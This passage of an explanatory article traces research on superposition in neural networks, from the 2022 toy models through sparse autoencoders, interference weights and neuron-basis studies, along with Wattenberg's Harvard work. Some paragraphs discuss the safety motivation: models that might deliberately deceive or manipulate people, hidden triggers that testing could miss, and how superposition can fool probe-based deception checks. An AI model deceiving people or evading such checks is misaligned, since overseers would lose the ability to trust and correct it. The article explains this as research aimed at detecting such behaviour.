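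This fits the 2022 team's description, in which correlated features sit at right angles if there is room and otherwise close together. But it limits where researchers can rely on local orthogonal bases. No two months were at right angles in the network with 1,000 dimensions, and the months approached right angles only when the network had more room. The newer work also changes the explanation for why related features sit close together. The 2022 paper treated positive interference as the less harmful kind, but the text experiments show that it can be useful.

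Features can form a meaningful arrangement even when the network has stored them poorly. Words that the network reconstructed poorly still fell into sensible clusters, apparently because it had learned what kind of word each one was without learning to identify it. Circles can also form without correlated features. Networks trained to add numbers on a clock-like scale form circles, although their inputs are uncorrelated, because the sines and cosines of angles are useful for the calculation.

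The text experiments use a very simple network, but Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer trained to list the words seen so far. A transformer is the kind of network behind language models, and this one is small. They do not yet have a full mathematical account of when a network will use interference and when it will filter it out.

### Whether separately trained networks agree

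In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly correlations determine the arrangement. Their classifier compresses its input through a narrow layer and picks the class with the most evidence. Its task differs from that of the ReLU output model, but it also has to fit more directions than it has dimensions.

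They trained ten networks from different random starting points for each kind of data. For each network, they listed the cosines of the angles between each pair of class directions, then correlated the lists for each pair of networks. A correlation of 1 means that two networks have the same pattern of angles, even if one is rotated relative to the other.

With six classes and two dimensions, the average score was 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated. It rose to 0.47 when the inputs came in pairs that were active together. This pairing placed paired classes at right angles but did not determine the rest of the arrangement. When all the classes were correlated in a circle, so that each tended to be active with its neighbours, the score reached 0.92. With 90 classes and 30 dimensions, the scores for the same three conditions were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80.

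Correlations across the whole set of features can therefore nearly determine the arrangement, while correlations within pairs leave much of it to chance, especially in larger networks. This supports the 2022 team's doubts about finding polysemantic neurons by comparing networks, at least where features are widely correlated. But the evidence is indirect, because the score compares angles between directions and does not show which features share a neuron.

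## Later work at Anthropic and Harvard, and Wattenberg's place in the research community

The Toy Models team studied superposition partly for AI safety. They wanted researchers to be able to say with confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Testing a model on examples cannot establish this, because nobody may have thought to try the input that triggers the behaviour. Elhage and colleagues argued that a complete list of the model's features would help, because researchers could go through every feature and argue that certain mechanisms do not exist in the network.

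If every feature had its own neuron, listing the neurons would also list the features. With superposition, the features lie along directions that nobody knows in advance. Conversely, anyone who knew all the directions could use compressed sensing to expand the network's activity into that of a larger network with one neuron per feature. The team therefore called any method of listing all the features a "solution to superposition".

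Superposition also makes simpler checks less reliable. A researcher might look for deception by measuring how closely a model's internal state matches its states on known examples of deception. Superposition gives unrelated features overlapping directions, so a feature that has nothing to do with deception can also produce a high score.

Wattenberg's study of correlated features found local bases, which seemed to offer a partial way around superposition because features that often occur together hardly interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues thought this was not enough for safety. A local basis explains a model only on a narrow range of inputs, but a claim about what the model will never do has to cover all inputs, including ones unlike its training data.

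### Three ways out

The team proposed three approaches: train models that have no superposition, find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or change the model just enough to make its features easier to find.

Superposition is easy to remove from the toy networks by penalizing the activity of the compressed layer, though this raises the loss. The abrupt switches in the phase diagrams gave the team some hope for larger models, because they imply that superposition can disappear completely instead of only shrinking. But language models probably benefit a lot from superposition. They store facts about people as little known as several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes). Giving every feature this rare its own neuron would take an enormous number of neurons.

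Elhage and colleagues pointed out that models are limited by computation rather than by the number of neurons. A mixture-of-experts model splits its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks on each input, so neurons that deal with German need not run on French text. Such a model can have more neurons for the same amount of computation, so the team expected it to have less superposition.

Finding the features after training does not affect the model's performance, but it requires a huge calculation. The team imagined a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, which researchers would have to break down into perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons. They would also have to decide how many features to look for.

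### Sparse autoencoders

Anthropic tried all three approaches and settled on finding features after training. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues reported the results in *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023). "Toy Models of Superposition" has sixteen authors, and six of them, including Olah, Hume and Schiefer, also worked on this paper. Wattenberg is not listed as an author.

Bricken and colleagues gave up on training models without superposition because it did not make the neurons monosemantic. Even when they ruled out superposition by letting only one neuron be active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic.

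They explained this with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data have four features, exactly one of which is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss is then (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

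The result depends on cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, which scores the probability given to the correct token. The toy networks of 2022 used squared error, which does not necessarily favour polysemantic neurons in this way. Crossing one of the sharp borders in the phase diagrams can remove superposition without making the neurons any easier to understand, so the borders were a weaker reason for hope than they had seemed.

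A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It rewrites a list of neuron activations *x* as a sum of feature directions **d**ᵢ, each multiplied by the strength *f*ᵢ of its feature, plus a constant *b*:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The autoencoder computes the feature strengths with one layer of weights and a ReLU, then rebuilds *x* with another layer. Its training loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero. In a sense, the autoencoder reverses the toy network's compression.

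Bricken and colleagues tried several existing methods for this problem that were more powerful than sparse autoencoders, but they worried that such methods could recover features the language model itself cannot access. A sparse autoencoder is built much like a layer of the model, so it should have similar abilities.

They applied it to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Using eight billion samples of the layer's activity, they trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features, and studied the 4,096 features of one autoencoder in detail. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable and that the features accounted for a substantial part of what the layer did. But they found no satisfactory single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, and they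 still had to choose the number of features themselves.

Bricken and colleagues present their method as one of the three approaches in the 2022 paper, and they mention other groups that began working on sparse autoencoders in response to that paper.

### Interference in the weights

To read a network like a program, a researcher needs to know both its features and how they affect one another, and superposition corrupts those connections too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) returned to the 2022 network to study this problem in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They thanked Wattenberg and four others for comments on an early draft.

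Olah and colleagues read the matrix *W*ᵀ*W* as a table of connections from each input feature to each output feature. The network's task is to copy its input, so ideally each feature would connect only to itself. The other connections, which they call interference weights, exist because the features have to share dimensions. They are real connections, but they make the network's answers worse or at best don't help.

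In two training runs of a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, each from a different random starting point, the useful weights were much the same, while the interference weights were unrelated. Similar patterns had appeared in the one-layer language model of 2023. The useful weights also tended to be larger than the interference weights, but not in a harder task, where 128 features shared 16 dimensions and affected one another in more complicated ways. There, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so researchers could not simply ignore the small ones.

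A more reliable test is to delete a connection and see whether the loss rises. But *n* features have *n*² connections to test, and Anthropic was already extracting tens of millions of features from its models.

In an appendix, Olah and colleagues returned to correlated features, using a setup like the one from 2022. They used two sets of 100 features, with only one set active at a time. The weights between the sets varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. This fits the earlier finding that networks put most of the interference between features that do not occur together.

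In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then looked for interference weights in a network trained on real text and code. Their one-layer transformer has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens but passes information through only 256 dimensions. They expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

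In one example, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after reading as far as "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions" as the next token. That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. Other parts of the network usually outweigh it. The researchers could therefore find interference even between tokens, where there is no doubt about what the features are.

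Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the model's output raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.33. But nearly half of a random sample of connections helped at least slightly on average. Even after removing the interference, researchers may have tens of millions of connections to interpret in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues concluded that identifying interference weights is "necessary but not sufficient" for understanding a network's overall mechanism, and suspected they would need a better set of basic units than tokens and features.

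In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had historically focused on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Examples include detecting misaligned intentions that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Sparse autoencoders remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June includes a new variant that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

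### Superposition and the size of language models

Outside Anthropic, the toy network has also helped to explain why larger language models perform better. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, adapted it by making some features more common than others and controlling the amount of superposition directly. The network stored few features when they penalised large weights, and nearly all of them when they pushed every feature's arrow towards length 1.

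As in Guo and colleagues' networks, the loss came mostly from dropped features or from interference, depending on how many features the network stored. When it stored only the most common features, the benefit of extra dimensions depended on how quickly the features became rarer. When it stored them all, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for many distributions of feature frequencies, but faster if the frequencies dropped off very steeply.

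If many arrows of length 1 share *m* dimensions and spread out as evenly as possible, the square of a typical overlap is about 1/*m*. For example, with 50,000 arrows in 1,000 dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least 0.03. Doubling the number of dimensions therefore roughly halves both the squared overlaps and the loss from interference.

Liu and colleagues then measured four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the model's internal state into predictions. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/*m*. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as *m* to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy network's −1.

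This is good evidence that language models represent their vocabularies in overlapping directions, as they must when they have more tokens than dimensions. It is weaker evidence that superposition causes the improvement with size, because wider models in these families are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues did not measure separately how much depth contributes. They also did not test more abstract features, such as concepts, for which there is no agreed list.

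### Second thoughts about neurons

Several studies from 2026 question the observation that started this research, that neurons are too polysemantic to study individually. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely using neurons as using the features of sparse autoencoders.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He and Olah had found the circuit that first illustrated superposition, in which the image classifier InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. He now says they misinterpreted it, because nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons. He attributes InceptionV1's messy late layers to its design. With later improvements to the architecture, and the same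 size and training data, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one concept.

Goodfire followed it with more systematic measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations on each input raised the loss by only 2.9%, and most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role. Given short written descriptions of the neurons, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether they would fire in a passage, compared with random text. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons to be genuinely polysemantic. Thomas McGrath, who had solved the two-feature toy network in 2022, is a co-author.

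Some neurons look polysemantic only because researchers have focused on what makes them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

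These results weaken the case that superposition explains polysemantic neurons, but they don't contradict Wattenberg's results or the rest of the toy network's geometry. The toy network's compressed layer has no activation function, so rotating all its arrows together wouldn't change any output. That makes it more like the residual stream, the shared channel through which a transformer's layers pass information, than like a layer of neurons. Liu and colleagues and Turner and colleagues found overlapping directions in the residual stream, and those can exist even if most neurons have a clear role.

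### Features as directions in the Harvard group's work

Wattenberg's Harvard group meanwhile worked on a more basic assumption, that features are directions. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li, Wattenberg and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read the network's internal state, to identify whether each square was black, white or empty.

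Linear probes, which can only detect directions, were wrong about 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes cut the error to 1.7%. When the researchers changed the internal state to alter the board decoded by a probe, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. Othello-GPT had therefore learned to track the game, apparently without using directions.

Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Wattenberg found the missing directions later in 2023, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network represents whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Since the players alternate, the direction that means "black" on one turn means "white" on the next, which is why the linear probes had failed. Bricken and colleagues highlighted this exchange as a case where an apparent counterexample to the idea that features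 are directions turned out to support it.

The Othello studies share a theme with "Toy Models of Superposition" but do not extend its results. The board has 64 squares with three possible states each, so the network's 512 dimensions could store the whole board without superposition.

The group's later work on sparse autoencoders is more closely related to "Toy Models of Superposition", because the method grew out of attempts to undo superposition. *Archetypal SAE* (2025), by Thomas Fel, Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Wattenberg and colleagues, addressed a serious weakness of the method, which is that training an autoencoder twice on similar data can produce very different lists of features. This makes it hard to believe that either list shows the features the model actually uses. The researchers required each feature direction to be a weighted average of real data points, which made the lists much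 more stable. A slightly looser version also reconstructed the data as well as the best existing methods.

Fel, Wattenberg and colleagues then questioned whether directions are the right way to describe concepts. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, they extracted 32,000 features from DINOv2, an image model. The feature directions were spread less evenly than they would be if the model only minimised interference between independent features. Some features were also active much more often than the assumption of sparsity suggests. The researchers proposed that the model represents each image patch as a blend of a few typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. A concept would then be a region with these examples at its corners, and a single direction would capture only part of it. Several signs support this idea, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis.

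### Wattenberg among interpretability researchers

These papers also show how closely connected the field is. David Bau, who co-wrote the first Othello study, was a postdoctoral researcher in Wattenberg's lab before starting his own interpretability group at Northeastern University. Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that later turned to more practical work.

The broadest collaboration is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's unsolved problems. It brought together researchers from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, including Wattenberg from Harvard. His co-authors include Lindsey and Joshua Batson of Anthropic, and Jeff Wu, who had reproduced some of the 2022 results while at OpenAI. Because the review has so many authors, it is a better guide to what the field agreed on than to Wattenberg's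 own opinions.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats the problem behind superposition as unsolved. It says that networks do not naturally divide into the parts their designers gave them, such as neurons and layers. It covers sparse autoencoders as one way to find better parts, but concludes that current decomposition methods lack solid theoretical foundations. It also leaves open the possibility of building models that are easier to take apart, although Bricken and colleagues had concluded that architectural changes could not make a language model's neurons fully monosemantic.
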